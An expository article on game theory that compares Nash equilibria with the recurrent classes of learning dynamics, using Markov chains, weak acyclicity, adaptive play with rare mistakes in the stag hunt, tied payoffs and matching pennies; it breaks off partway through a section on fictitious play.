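# Nash equilibria and the recurrent classes of learning dynamics: when they coincide and when they differ

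## Games, learning rules and the states that play never leaves

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player in a game such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is the standard prediction of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. John Nash proposed it in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. The definition does not specify how players would reach an equilibrium. Research on learning in games studies where play goes when players revise their actions round after round according to a fixed rule. If play has only finitely many possible states, it eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, which probability theorists call a recurrent class.

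Economists often defend the Nash equilibrium as if it were the same thing as the states that play never leaves. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras give the informal argument as "Players will eventually end up there", and then dispute it. Players do sometimes end up at an equilibrium, depending on the payoffs and the learning rule they follow.

### Profiles, replies and equilibria

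A finite game has a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for each action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. With two players, the profiles are the cells of a table. Saran and Serrano (2010) give a small example in *Regret Matching with Finite Memory*. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

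| | Column L | Column R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row U** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row D** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

At the profile (M, L), the row player's payoff is 0. Against L, action U would give the row player 1 and action D would give 2. Both are better replies, meaning actions that give a player a strictly higher payoff than the current one if the other players don't change theirs. Only D is a best reply, meaning an action that gives the highest possible payoff against the other players' actions.

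Write $a_i$ for player $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, a_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative action $b_i$. In other words, nobody has a better reply. If the inequality is strict for every player and every alternative, so that anyone who deviates alone loses by it, the equilibrium is strict. If some deviation costs the deviator nothing, it is weak. The game in the table has no pure equilibrium of either sort, because in each of the six cells one player would rather be somewhere else.

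The game does have a mixed equilibrium. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and players compare mixed strategies by expected payoff. Suppose the row player chooses M or D with probability 1/2 each, and the column player chooses L or R in the same way. The row player then expects 1 from either M or D and 1/2 from U, while the column player expects 1/2 from either column. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the game's only one. It is weak, like every equilibrium in which a player randomises, because a player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from both and so loses nothing by always playing one of them.

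Economists use a separate criterion, Pareto efficiency, to judge whether an outcome is good for the players. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative gives one player more without giving another less. The profile (U, L), with payoffs of 1 and 0, is not Pareto-efficient because (D, L) gives the row player 2 and the column player no less. The profile (M, R) is Pareto-efficient, although the column player would immediately deviate from it.

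When play keeps moving, no single cell describes what the players get, so it is natural to look at each player's average payoff over many rounds. These averages are efficient if no other way of dividing time among the cells would raise one player's average without lowering another's. In every cell of this game, the row player's payoff plus twice the column player's is at most 2, so the same sum for their average payoffs is also at most 2. Any pair of averages that reaches 2 is therefore efficient. The mixed equilibrium reaches it, with expected payoffs of 1 for the row player and 1/2 for the column player.

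### Chains and the states that trap them

The mathematics of states that play never leaves comes from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states in steps, called transitions, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. Tsitsiklis and Jaillet, in *Markov processes*, state this condition as "given current state, the past doesn't matter". Here is a chain with five states, unrelated to any game.

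| Present state | Next state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | 1 or 4, with probability 1/2 each |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 or 5, with probability 1/2 each |

A state is recurrent if the chain can return to it from every state reachable from it, and transient otherwise. States 1 and 2 are transient. The chain may move between them for a while, but at every step it has an even chance of leaving the pair for good, so the probability that it is still there after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. State 3 is absorbing, which means that the chain stays there once it arrives. States 4 and 5 form a recurrent class because the chain never leaves the pair and can get from either state to the other. Neither state is a recurrent class alone, since the chain moves out of each. All five states together are not a recurrent class either, because a recurrent class cannot contain a smaller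 set that the chain never leaves.

The recurrent class the chain ends in depends on the starting state and on chance. Let $a$ be the probability of ending in the pair {4, 5} from state 1, and $b$ the same probability from state 2. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, so $a = b/2$. State 2 leads to state 1 or into the pair with equal probability, so $b = a/2 + 1/2$. The solution is $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$. Once inside the pair, the chain spends a third of its time in state 4 and two thirds in state 5 in the long run, however it got there. These shares are the stationary distribution of the class and are needed to calculate average payoffs.

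MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on finite-state Markov chains* (2005) state that a finite chain eventually enters a recurrent state with probability 1. From any transient state, the chain can reach a state from which it cannot return. If that state is also transient, the same argument applies, and no state can appear twice in the resulting sequence. Since there are finitely many states, the sequence must end, and it can end only at a recurrent state. So there is a number of steps $k$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that, from any starting state, the chain is in a recurrent class after $k$ steps with probability at least $p$. The probability that it is still outside every recurrent class after $nk$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

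### How a game and a rule make a chain

A learning rule adds transitions to a payoff table by specifying how each player picks the next action from past play or payoffs. To build the chain, one defines the states so that each contains all the information the rule uses, then calculates the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state.

In the simplest construction, the state is the last action profile. A randomly chosen player switches to a best reply if doing so raises their payoff and otherwise keeps their current action. The six cells of the table are the states, and from (U, R), for example, the only possible move is to (M, R).

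Players may also remember more. Saran and Serrano take the last $m$ profiles as the state, so a game with six profiles and a memory of three rounds has 216 states. Each round adds the newest profile to the memory and drops the oldest. Their players follow regret matching. Each player works out what her average payoff over the remembered rounds would have been with some other action in place of her latest one. She has a positive probability of switching to actions that would have given her a higher average, and a positive probability of keeping her latest action.

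When players remember more than one round, a state is a history of profiles rather than a single profile. The natural counterpart of a pure equilibrium is then the state in which players chose the equilibrium profile in every remembered round.

### The preference graph

When players move one at a time and look only at the current profile, the preference graph can replace the table of probabilities. It has a point for every profile, and an arrow from one profile to another if they differ in only one player's action and the change raises that player's payoff. The graph shows which changes raise a player's payoff, but not by how much.

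*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced the matching notion of a stable outcome, the sink equilibrium. This is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other by following arrows. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) points out that if players move at random along the arrows, the sink equilibria are exactly the recurrent classes of that walk. Every finite game therefore has at least one sink equilibrium. The name is misleading, because a sink equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium of any kind.

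Authors differ on which arrows to draw. In their general definition, Goemans and colleagues allow any move that happens with positive probability, but they then work only with best replies. Papadimitriou and Piliouras draw an arrow for every strictly better reply. Abbadi and colleagues also draw arrows for changes that leave the mover's payoff the same, so a tie gives an arrow in each direction. The three conventions give three different answers in Saran and Serrano's small game.

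- With best replies only, play ends in the cycle (M, L) → (D, L) → (D, R) → (M, R) → (M, L), which has four profiles.
- With all strictly better replies, the row player at (M, L) may also switch to U, which pays 1 instead of 0. That brings in (U, L), and the trap has five profiles.
- With ties as well, the column player at (U, L) may drift to R, since both columns pay her 0 there. Now the trap is the whole game.

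The average payoffs also differ. Around the four-profile cycle, the row player averages 1 and the column player 1/2, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and these averages are efficient. The five-profile trap arises in the same game when the players are slightly less choosy. Suppose the row player at (M, L) picks U or D with equal probability. Play then spends a ninth of its time at (U, L) and two ninths at each of the other four profiles. The row player still averages 1, but the column player's average falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

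A game by itself has no recurrent classes. They belong to the game together with a rule, which must specify who moves, whether players move in turn or all at once, what they remember, and what they do at ties. A more drastic change of rule is to have players imitate, as in a process that Josephson and Matros studied in 2004 and Saran and Serrano review. Each player samples remembered rounds and repeats whichever of her own actions did best on average in the sample. If her memory holds only one action, she can only repeat it. Every profile, whether or not it is an equilibrium, therefore becomes absorbing once it fills the memory. In the game above, imitators can stay at (U, R) forever with a payoff of 0 each, although the row player could get 2 by switching to M.

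### Two questions in one

Nash equilibria and recurrent classes coincide if every Nash equilibrium is a recurrent class and every recurrent class is a Nash equilibrium. Under the same learning rule, a game can meet one of these conditions but not the other.

If players move only when they strictly gain, a pure equilibrium is an absorbing state, because no player can gain by moving. If they also move at ties, only strict equilibria are sure to be absorbing. In the graph that Abbadi and colleagues use, the profiles with no outgoing arrows are exactly the strict equilibria.

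Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, observe that the mixed equilibrium and the sink equilibrium both exist in every game and both generalise the pure equilibrium, but in different ways. A mixed equilibrium is a set of probabilities, while a sink equilibrium is a set of profiles. A mixed equilibrium in which at least one player randomises cannot be a state of a chain whose states are profiles, so on a literal reading it is never a recurrent class of such a chain.

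There are two ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to let the players adjust their probabilities directly, so that the states are mixed strategies. In continuous time, the counterpart of a recurrent class is then defined using chain recurrence, a weaker notion of return that allows arbitrarily small jumps along the way. The other is to keep the chain on profiles and compare the share of time that play spends in each cell with the cell's probability in equilibrium. In Saran and Serrano's game, the best-reply cycle spends a quarter of its time in each of its four cells, which exactly matches the mixed equilibrium, where each player independently chooses each action with probability one half. The players are still not playing the equilibrium, because whoever moves next always has a strict incentive to switch, and the present cell determines the next one.

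## The stag hunt: a game in which equilibria and recurrent classes coincide

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, so a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. A hare is worth less, but a hunter can catch one alone. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, gives the game these payoffs, with the row player's first.

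| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each hunter does best to match the other. A hunter gets 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare if the other plays Stag, and 0 from Stag and 2 from Hare if the other plays Hare. So (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both strict equilibria. Only (Stag, Stag) is Pareto-efficient, since it gives both players more than any other outcome.

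Suppose that in each round a fair coin picks one player, who switches to a best reply if she isn't already playing one. The four cells are then the states of a Markov chain, with these moves:

| Present profile | If the row player revises | If the column player revises |
|---|---|---|
| (Stag, Stag) | (Stag, Stag) | (Stag, Stag) |
| (Stag, Hare) | (Hare, Hare) | (Stag, Stag) |
| (Hare, Stag) | (Stag, Stag) | (Hare, Hare) |
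| (Hare, Hare) | (Hare, Hare) | (Hare, Hare) |

The two pure equilibria are absorbing. From either of the other profiles, whoever revises copies the other hunter, so play moves in one round to (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare), each with probability 1/2. The chain's recurrent classes are therefore exactly the two pure equilibria. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 2/3, but no state of this chain can represent it.

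Both players can be worse off in one absorbing state than in another. Two hunters at (Hare, Hare) would both prefer (Stag, Stag), but one who switches alone drops from 2 to 0. The difference in payoff between the two states can be arbitrarily large. For example, adding 100 to a player's payoff whenever the other hunter chooses Stag turns 4 into 104 and 3 into 103. This bonus doesn't depend on the player's own action, so the best replies and the chain stay the same. But each hunter now earns 102 less at (Hare, Hare) than at (Stag, Stag), instead of 2 less.

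### Why play never leaves an equilibrium

As explained earlier, players in any finite game who switch actions only when they strictly gain never leave a pure equilibrium, so the stag hunt's pure equilibria are absorbing. This holds whether players revise in turn or all at once, because each compares her actions against the same current profile.

The converse, that any profile play never leaves is a pure equilibrium, holds if players take every available better reply with positive probability. At a profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one player has a better reply, so play eventually leaves it.

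It is enough that a player who has better replies chooses at least one of them with positive probability. Players who choose only best replies meet this condition, since anyone with a better reply also has a best reply that beats her current action. The imitators in the previous section don't meet it, because they never try an action that is missing from their memory.

Under these assumptions, the recurrent classes with a single profile are exactly the pure equilibria. A recurrent class can also contain several profiles, so the fact that every pure equilibrium is absorbing does not imply that every recurrent class is an equilibrium. Saran and Serrano's three-by-two game, for example, has no pure equilibrium, and best-reply players end in a cycle. Even when a pure equilibrium exists, players may not reach it. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*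 (2024) gives a game with exactly one pure equilibrium and some profiles from which no sequence of better replies leads to it.

### Weak acyclicity

The missing condition is that from every profile, at least one path of better replies leads to a pure equilibrium. Game theorists call a game with this property weakly acyclic. Other paths may cycle, as long as every profile on them also has a path to a pure equilibrium.

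Suppose that one player revises at a time, that each player has a positive chance of being chosen, and that the chosen player switches to each better reply with positive probability and never makes any other move. Then in a weakly acyclic game, every recurrent class consists of a single pure equilibrium. To prove this, take any profile $a$ in a recurrent class $C$. Because the game is weakly acyclic, some path of better replies leads from $a$ to a pure equilibrium $e$. Each step has positive probability, so play can reach $e$ from $a$, and since play never leaves $C$, $e$ belongs to $C$. No player has a better reply at $e$, so play never leaves $e$. Every state in a recurrent class can be reached from every other, so $C$ contains only $e$.

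The condition is also necessary. A finite chain eventually enters a recurrent class from any starting point, so if all the recurrent classes are pure equilibria, some sequence of possible moves, each a better reply, leads from every profile to an equilibrium. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) states the equivalence in terms of sink equilibria: a game is weakly acyclic if and only if every sink equilibrium is a single profile. The same proof works for players who use only best replies, if the paths also consist of best replies.

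Potential games are the best-known weakly acyclic games. In a potential game, one can assign each profile a number, its potential, that rises whenever a player moves to a better reply. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so every path of better replies must end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium, where no player has a better reply. Potential games therefore have no cycles of better replies, which is more than weak acyclicity requires.

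The stag hunt has a potential of 1 at (Stag, Stag), 2 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 at the other two profiles. When one hunter switches actions, the change in potential equals the change in that hunter's payoff. A hunter gains 1 by switching from Hare to Stag when the other hunts stag, and 2 by switching from Stag to Hare when the other hunts hare. The potential is highest at (Hare, Hare), even though both players earn less there than at (Stag, Stag), because it reflects what a player loses by deviating alone, not their joint payoff.

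Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate the wider class with an example based on internet routing, in which a cycle exists but play need not stay in it. Three players send traffic to the same destination, either directly or through one another. Player 1's favourite route goes through player 3 and then player 2. Her second choice is to send directly, and her third is to send through player 3 alone. The other two have the same kind of preferences. Player 2's favourite route goes through 1 and then 3, and player 3's goes through 2 and then 1. Other routes are useless to them. In the only pure equilibrium, everyone sends directly.

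Suppose players 1 and 2 send directly and player 3 sends through player 2. Player 3 gets her third choice and would rather send directly. Player 1 could get her favourite route by sending through player 3.

- If player 3 revises first, everyone sends directly and play has reached the equilibrium.
- If player 1 revises first, she gets her favourite route. Player 3 then switches to sending directly, which leaves player 1 with her third choice and gives player 2 the chance of a favourite route. This is the earlier situation with the players' roles rotated.

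Three such rotations bring play back to where it started, so the players could cycle forever if they revised in the wrong order. If the order is random, each rotation has a 1/2 chance of ending at the equilibrium instead, so the players complete the cycle with probability 1/8. The cycle is therefore transient, and the equilibrium is the only recurrent class.

It also matters whether players consider all better replies or only the best ones. Fabrikant and colleagues show this with a game whose actions are relabelled here as A, B and C.

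| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

Players who use only best replies and start in one of the four top-left cells never leave them. They cycle through (A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, A) → (A, A), and each averages 1. At (A, B), the row player gets 0 and could get 2 from B or 1 from C. If she sometimes chooses C, the column player may respond with C as well, and both then earn 3 forever. Being less choosy therefore triples both players' average payoffs here, whereas in Saran and Serrano's game the column player's average fell when the row player became less choosy.

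*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) examines how common these properties are among games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties. Games without best-reply cycles, which include the potential games, become vanishingly rare as the number of players or actions grows. Weakly acyclic games are usually common. With three players and many actions, about 98.7% of games have an even stronger property, which the stag hunt shares: from any profile that isn't an equilibrium, best replies can lead to every pure equilibrium. With four players, about 99.998% of games have it.

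Two-player games are the exception. As the number of actions grows, the fraction that are weakly acyclic falls to zero under best replies but rises to one under better replies. So in a typical large two-player game with a pure equilibrium, players will reach an equilibrium if they accept any improvement, but may never reach one if they switch only to best replies.

### Adaptive play

So far, players have reacted only to the latest profile. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies adaptive play, a process in which players learn from a partial record of the past. In each round, every player samples $k$ of the last $m$ rounds at random, without replacement. She treats the frequencies of the other players' actions in her sample as a forecast and plays a best reply to it. All players choose at the same time, and the state is the list of the last $m$ profiles.

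Suppose the other hunter chose Stag in a fraction $q$ of a player's sample. The player expects $4q$ from Stag and $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$ from Hare, so Stag is better only if $q > 2/3$.

Young calls an absorbing state of this process a convention. The conventions are exactly the states in which players have chosen the same strict equilibrium in all $m$ remembered rounds. If a strict equilibrium fills the memory, every sample contains only that equilibrium, so each player's unique best reply is to repeat her action. Conversely, an absorbing state must consist of one profile repeated $m$ times, because each round deletes the oldest profile and adds a new one. Each player must also be certain to repeat her action, so it must be her only best reply to the others' actions. The repeated profile is therefore a strict equilibrium.

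Young proved that adaptive play reaches a convention with probability 1 if the game is weakly acyclic and $k$ is small enough compared with $m$. Here, the paths in the definition of weak acyclicity must consist of best replies and end at strict equilibria. The proof shows that players can follow such a path by chance.

1. With positive probability, each player keeps drawing the same sample and giving the same reply for $k$ rounds, which produces a run of $k$ identical profiles.
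2. If the repeated profile is a strict equilibrium, the players may now all sample that run, choose the equilibrium again, and continue until it fills the memory.
3. If it is not, the player who moves next on the path may sample the latest run and switch to her best reply, while the others sample the older rounds that led them to their present actions. After $k$ rounds of this, the next profile on the path has a run of its own, and the step can repeat.

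Play can therefore reach a convention from any state, and since the chain is finite, it eventually does so with probability 1.

The sample must be incomplete because step 3 needs players to respond to different parts of the record, so that one changes action while the others keep theirs. If everyone sees all $m$ rounds, two players can keep changing their actions together and never coordinate. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, show that any sample smaller than the full memory is enough in coordination games with two players and two actions, such as the stag hunt.

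Saran and Serrano prove a similar result for regret matching with finite memory, the rule described in the previous section. If the game is weakly acyclic under better replies, the recurrent classes are exactly the states in which every period in memory has the same pure equilibrium. Their players look at the whole memory instead of sampling from it. They can still switch actions at different times because of inertia, meaning that each player always has a positive probability of repeating her latest action.

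With positive probability, all players therefore keep the same actions for $m$ rounds, and the memory then contains only one profile. A player computes her regrets by comparing her payoff at that profile with the payoffs her other actions would give there, so she may switch to any better reply while the others keep their actions. If they all then repeat their actions for another $m$ rounds, the memory contains only the new profile. By repeating these steps, play can follow a path of better replies to an equilibrium. The equilibrium need not be strict, unlike a convention of adaptive play, because these players switch only when another action would have given a strictly higher payoff. Saran and Serrano also define weak acyclicity more broadly, allowing several players to change actions in the same step of a path.

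### Rare mistakes

Both results leave open which equilibrium the players will reach. In the stag hunt, this depends on the starting record and on chance, and hunters who reach the Hare convention stay there. Young therefore added a small probability $\varepsilon$ that a player makes a mistake and chooses an action at random.

Mistakes change the question, because nothing is absorbing any more. Any sequence of profiles can now occur by accident, so all possible histories together form one recurrent class, and neither equilibrium is a recurrent class however small $\varepsilon$ is. But play doesn't spend equal time everywhere. Let $\mu_\varepsilon(x)$ be the share of time that it spends in state $x$ in the long run. The state is stochastically stable if

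$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu_\varepsilon(x) > 0,$$

meaning that it keeps a positive share of the time as mistakes become arbitrarily rare. Young proved that every stochastically stable state is a convention, but some conventions are not stochastically stable.

We can find which convention survives in the stag hunt by counting mistakes. Suppose players remember the last 20 rounds and sample 10 of them. A player chooses Stag if her sample contains at least seven Stags, and Hare if it contains at least four Hares.

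If the players are in the Stag convention and the row player mistakenly chooses Hare in four rounds close together, the column player may draw all four in her sample and respond with Hare. She may keep doing so while those rounds stay in memory. Once she has chosen Hare four times, the row player may draw those four rounds and deliberately choose Hare. The players can then fill the memory with (Hare, Hare) without another mistake. Three mistakes would not be enough, because no sample could contain four Hares.

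By the same reasoning, if play starts in the Hare convention, the column player won't choose Stag until her sample contains seven Stags, so leaving takes seven mistakes. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the chance of leaving the Stag convention in a given period is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^4$, and the chance of leaving the Hare convention is proportional to $\varepsilon^7$. In the long run there must be as many switches in one direction as in the other. The ratio of time spent at Stag to time spent at Hare is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, and halving the mistake rate cuts this ratio to an eighth. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the share of time spent at (Hare, Hare) approaches one, although both players get a lower payoff there than at (Stag, Stag).

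This limit describes the very long run. Halving the mistake rate multiplies the expected duration of the Stag convention by about 16, so hunters who begin with a good record of cooperation may keep hunting stag for a very long time.

Hare wins because choosing Stag takes more confidence. A hunter does better with Stag only if the chance that the other hunts stag is more than two-thirds, whereas Hare is as good as Stag once the chance that the other hunts hare reaches one-third. (Hare, Hare) is called risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that a player loses more by deviating alone from it than from the other equilibrium. The loss is 2 at (Hare, Hare) and 1 at (Stag, Stag). According to *The Evolution of Conventions*, the stochastically stable equilibria are essentially the risk-dominant ones in games with two players and two actions, but stochastic stability and risk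 dominance can select different equilibria in larger games.

Rare mistakes do not always favour the worse equilibrium. If a successful stag hunt paid 6 instead of 4, a hunter would choose Stag whenever she was more than 40% sure that the other hunter would too, and mistakes would select (Stag, Stag). But which equilibrium they select does not depend on everything that makes an outcome good. The bonus of 100 for having a partner who hunts stag changes no best reply, so it leaves the counts of four and seven unchanged.

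### How the rule changes the selection

The selection also depends on how players sample. Hurkens (1994), in *Learning by Forgetful Players*, studied a similar process in which players sample with replacement, so the same round can appear in a sample several times without the player noticing. Play always ends in a minimal curb set, which in the stag hunt is one of the two strict equilibria. When players make rare mistakes, the process favours neither equilibrium.

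Suppose the row player chooses Hare once by mistake in the Stag convention. The column player may draw that one round ten times and conclude that the row player always hunts hare, so she responds with Hare. The row player may then draw her response ten times, and the two can reach the Hare convention. A single mistaken choice of Stag can take them back in the same way. Each switch has probability proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the players still spend a positive share of the time in each convention as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

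The four-state chain at the start of this section gives the same result if the player who revises picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. One mistake takes play out of either equilibrium, after which it is equally likely to go to (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare), so in the long run it spends equal time at both. The result changes if players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. Under the logit rule, a standard model of such mistakes, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{u/\eta}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff and $\eta$ is the noise level. The share of time the chain spends at each profile is then proportional to $e^{P/\eta}$, where $P$ is the profile's potential. With $\eta = 0.2$, it spends 99.3% of its time at (Hare, Hare) and 0.7% at (Stag, Stag).

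Hurkens found that with three players, rare mistakes can again select one equilibrium, even when the players sample with replacement. In one of his examples, each player chooses $a$ or $b$, and everyone receives the same payoff: 1 if nobody chooses $b$, 0 if one player does, 1 if two do and 2 if all three do. If everyone is choosing $a$, a single mistaken $b$ is enough to make $b$ the best reply for the other players. If everyone is choosing $b$, a player will switch to $a$ only if she expects both others to choose it, which takes two mistakes. Rare mistakes therefore select the equilibrium in which everyone chooses $b$, which this time is the efficient one.

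Players' attitudes to risk can reverse the selection in the stag hunt itself. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, consider a single population whose members meet at random and value an uncertain payoff $R$ at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

A positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to high payoffs, a negative one gives extra weight to low payoffs, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary expected payoff. With the payoffs used here, a member of the population prefers Stag once the fraction of others who hunt stag exceeds

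$$x^* = \frac{e^{2\beta} - 1}{(e^{4\beta} - e^{3\beta}) + (e^{2\beta} - 1)}.$$

For risk-neutral players, $x^*$ is 2/3. It falls as $\beta$ rises and is below 1/2 when $\beta$ is greater than about 0.28. In that case, if the population is large and all mistakes are equally likely, moving from Hare to Stag takes fewer mistakes than moving from Stag to Hare, so the population spends almost all its time hunting stag.

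## Matching pennies and tied payoffs: equilibria that play does not stay in

Play stays at the two pure equilibria of the stag hunt because a hunter who switches alone loses by it. In a weak equilibrium some switch costs nothing, so whether play stays there depends on what players do when two actions pay the same. The row player faces such a tie in this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
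| **D** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the column player chooses L, the row player gets 1 from either action. Every other comparison in the table is strict, so (U, L) is a weak equilibrium and (D, R) is a strict one.

### What players do at ties

Suppose again that a fair coin picks one player to revise in each round. If players move only when they strictly gain, both equilibria are absorbing, by the argument in the previous section. Now suppose the row player switches with probability $\delta$ when she is indifferent. At (U, L) she eventually moves to D. She loses nothing, but the column player now gets 0 and could get 2 by switching to R. If the column player revises next, play reaches (D, R) and stays there.

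The row player may drift back to U first, which only delays the outcome. Let $T$ be the expected number of rounds to reach (D, R) from (U, L), and $S$ the expected number from (D, L). Then

$$T = \frac{2}{\delta} + S, \qquad S = 1 + \frac{\delta}{2}\,T + \frac{1-\delta}{2}\,S,$$

which gives $S = 4$ and $T = 4 + 2/\delta$. The journey takes 6 rounds on average if the row player always switches when indifferent, and 204 if she does so one time in a hundred. However small $\delta$ is, (U, L) is transient.

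The game also has mixed equilibria next to (U, L). L is a best reply for the column player as long as the row player chooses U with probability at least 2/3, and against L the row player is indifferent between U and D. These equilibria form a continuous range, and the payoffs give the row player no reason to move along it. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, argue that a model of learning should then include the small influences that can move play along the range, which they call drift, because the stability of the whole range can depend on them. Here, if the column player occasionally chooses R by mistake, D has a slightly higher average payoff than U. The row player then chooses U less often, and the column player gives up L once that probability falls below 2/3.

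Drift doubles both players' payoffs in this game, but it can also take players away from a good equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, use a game with these payoffs (the labels are changed here):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C), where both players get the highest payoff in the table. But a player whose opponent chooses C is indifferent among all three actions. If players always choose best replies and sometimes switch between tied ones, one of them will eventually move from C to A or B. The other's best reply can then take play into the four top-left cells. From there, best replies only cycle through those four cells, and each player's payoff averages 1/2.

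Players who never move at ties would stay at (C, C), but best replies never bring them there from any other cell. Hart and Mas-Colell show that if each player knows only her own payoffs and reacts only to the last round, no rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A rule that did would have to keep a player where she is whenever she is already best-replying, because for all she knows the current profile is the game's only equilibrium. But in every cell of this game except (C, C), at least one player is best-replying, and the moves that remain never lead to (C, C).

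Players need to remember only two rounds for play to settle in a pure equilibrium. Under one such rule, each player repeats her action if the last two profiles were identical and her action is a best reply, and otherwise picks an action at random. Once (C, C) has been played twice in a row, play stays there, even though the equilibrium is weak. The same rule leads play to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

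Ties can also come from players' beliefs, even when the equilibrium is strict. In the stag hunt from the previous section, a hunter is indifferent if she expects Stag with probability 2/3. Suppose each hunter remembers only the last three rounds, in which the other chose Stag, Stag and Hare, in that order. Both are indifferent, and both might choose Stag. The new Stag would then replace the oldest one, so the remembered share of Stag would still be 2/3 and either hunter might choose Hare next. If they remembered every round, the share would rise to 3/4 and they would choose Stag from then on. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (1997) points out this difference between limited and unlimited memory.

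### Matching pennies

The four top-left cells of Hart and Mas-Colell's game are a version of matching pennies. Two players each show heads (H) or tails (T). The row player gets 1 if the coins match, the column player gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because the loser would always gain by switching. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2.

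If a fair coin picks which player revises, play follows the cycle (H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, H) → (H, H). All four profiles form one recurrent class, and play spends a quarter of its time in each. These shares equal the equilibrium probabilities, as in Saran and Serrano's three-by-two game, although no player randomizes.

The long-run frequencies of the four cells match the equilibrium only if the players revise equally often. Suppose the row player gets three chances to revise for every one that the column player gets. Play then stays, on average, three times as long in the cells where she wins as in the cells where she loses, so she wins 3/4 of the time instead of half. Each player still shows heads in half of all rounds, as in the equilibrium, but the frequencies of the four cells no longer match it.

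Whether the chain's long-run frequencies match the equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. If the row player's payoff at (H, H) rises from 1 to 3, the column player must show heads with probability 1/4 in equilibrium to make the row player indifferent. Heads then gives her an expected payoff of $3 \times 1/4$, and tails gives her $1 \times 3/4$. The row player's mix stays at 1/2 because the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The better replies haven't changed either, so a chain with fixed switching probabilities still spends a quarter of its time in each cell.

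If the probability of switching is proportional to the gain, the share of time play spends in each cell changes, but the shares still don't match the equilibrium. The row player then leaves (T, H) three times as fast as play leaves any other cell.

| Profile | Payoffs | Mixed equilibrium | Fixed switching probability | Switching in proportion to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H, H) | 3, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/10 |
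| (H, T) | 0, 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| (T, T) | 1, 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| (T, H) | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| **Average payoffs** | | 3/4, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 | 6/5, 2/5 |

With fixed switching probabilities, the trapped cycle is better than the equilibrium for the row player and no worse for the column player. It is still inefficient, because the row player would average 3/2 and the column player 1/2 if they spent half their time at (H, H) and half at (H, T). In the original game, every way of dividing time among the cells is efficient because the two payoffs always add up to 1.

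### Fictitious play

Players who react to the whole record of play do reach the equilibrium frequencies. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950 as a method of calculation, each player forecasts the other's action from the frequencies of past actions and plays a best reply. The size of the payoffs now matters because it determines the opponent's share of heads at which a player switches actions. In the tripled game, the row player shows heads when the column player's share of heads is above 1/4, and the column player shows tails when the row player's share of heads is above 1/2.

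The path is easiest to calculate in continuous time. Let the record begin with one unit of time in which the row player showed heads and tails equally and the column player showed only heads. Play then goes through four phases:

1. (H, T) for 3 units, until the column player's share of heads has fallen to 1/4 and the row player switches to tails.
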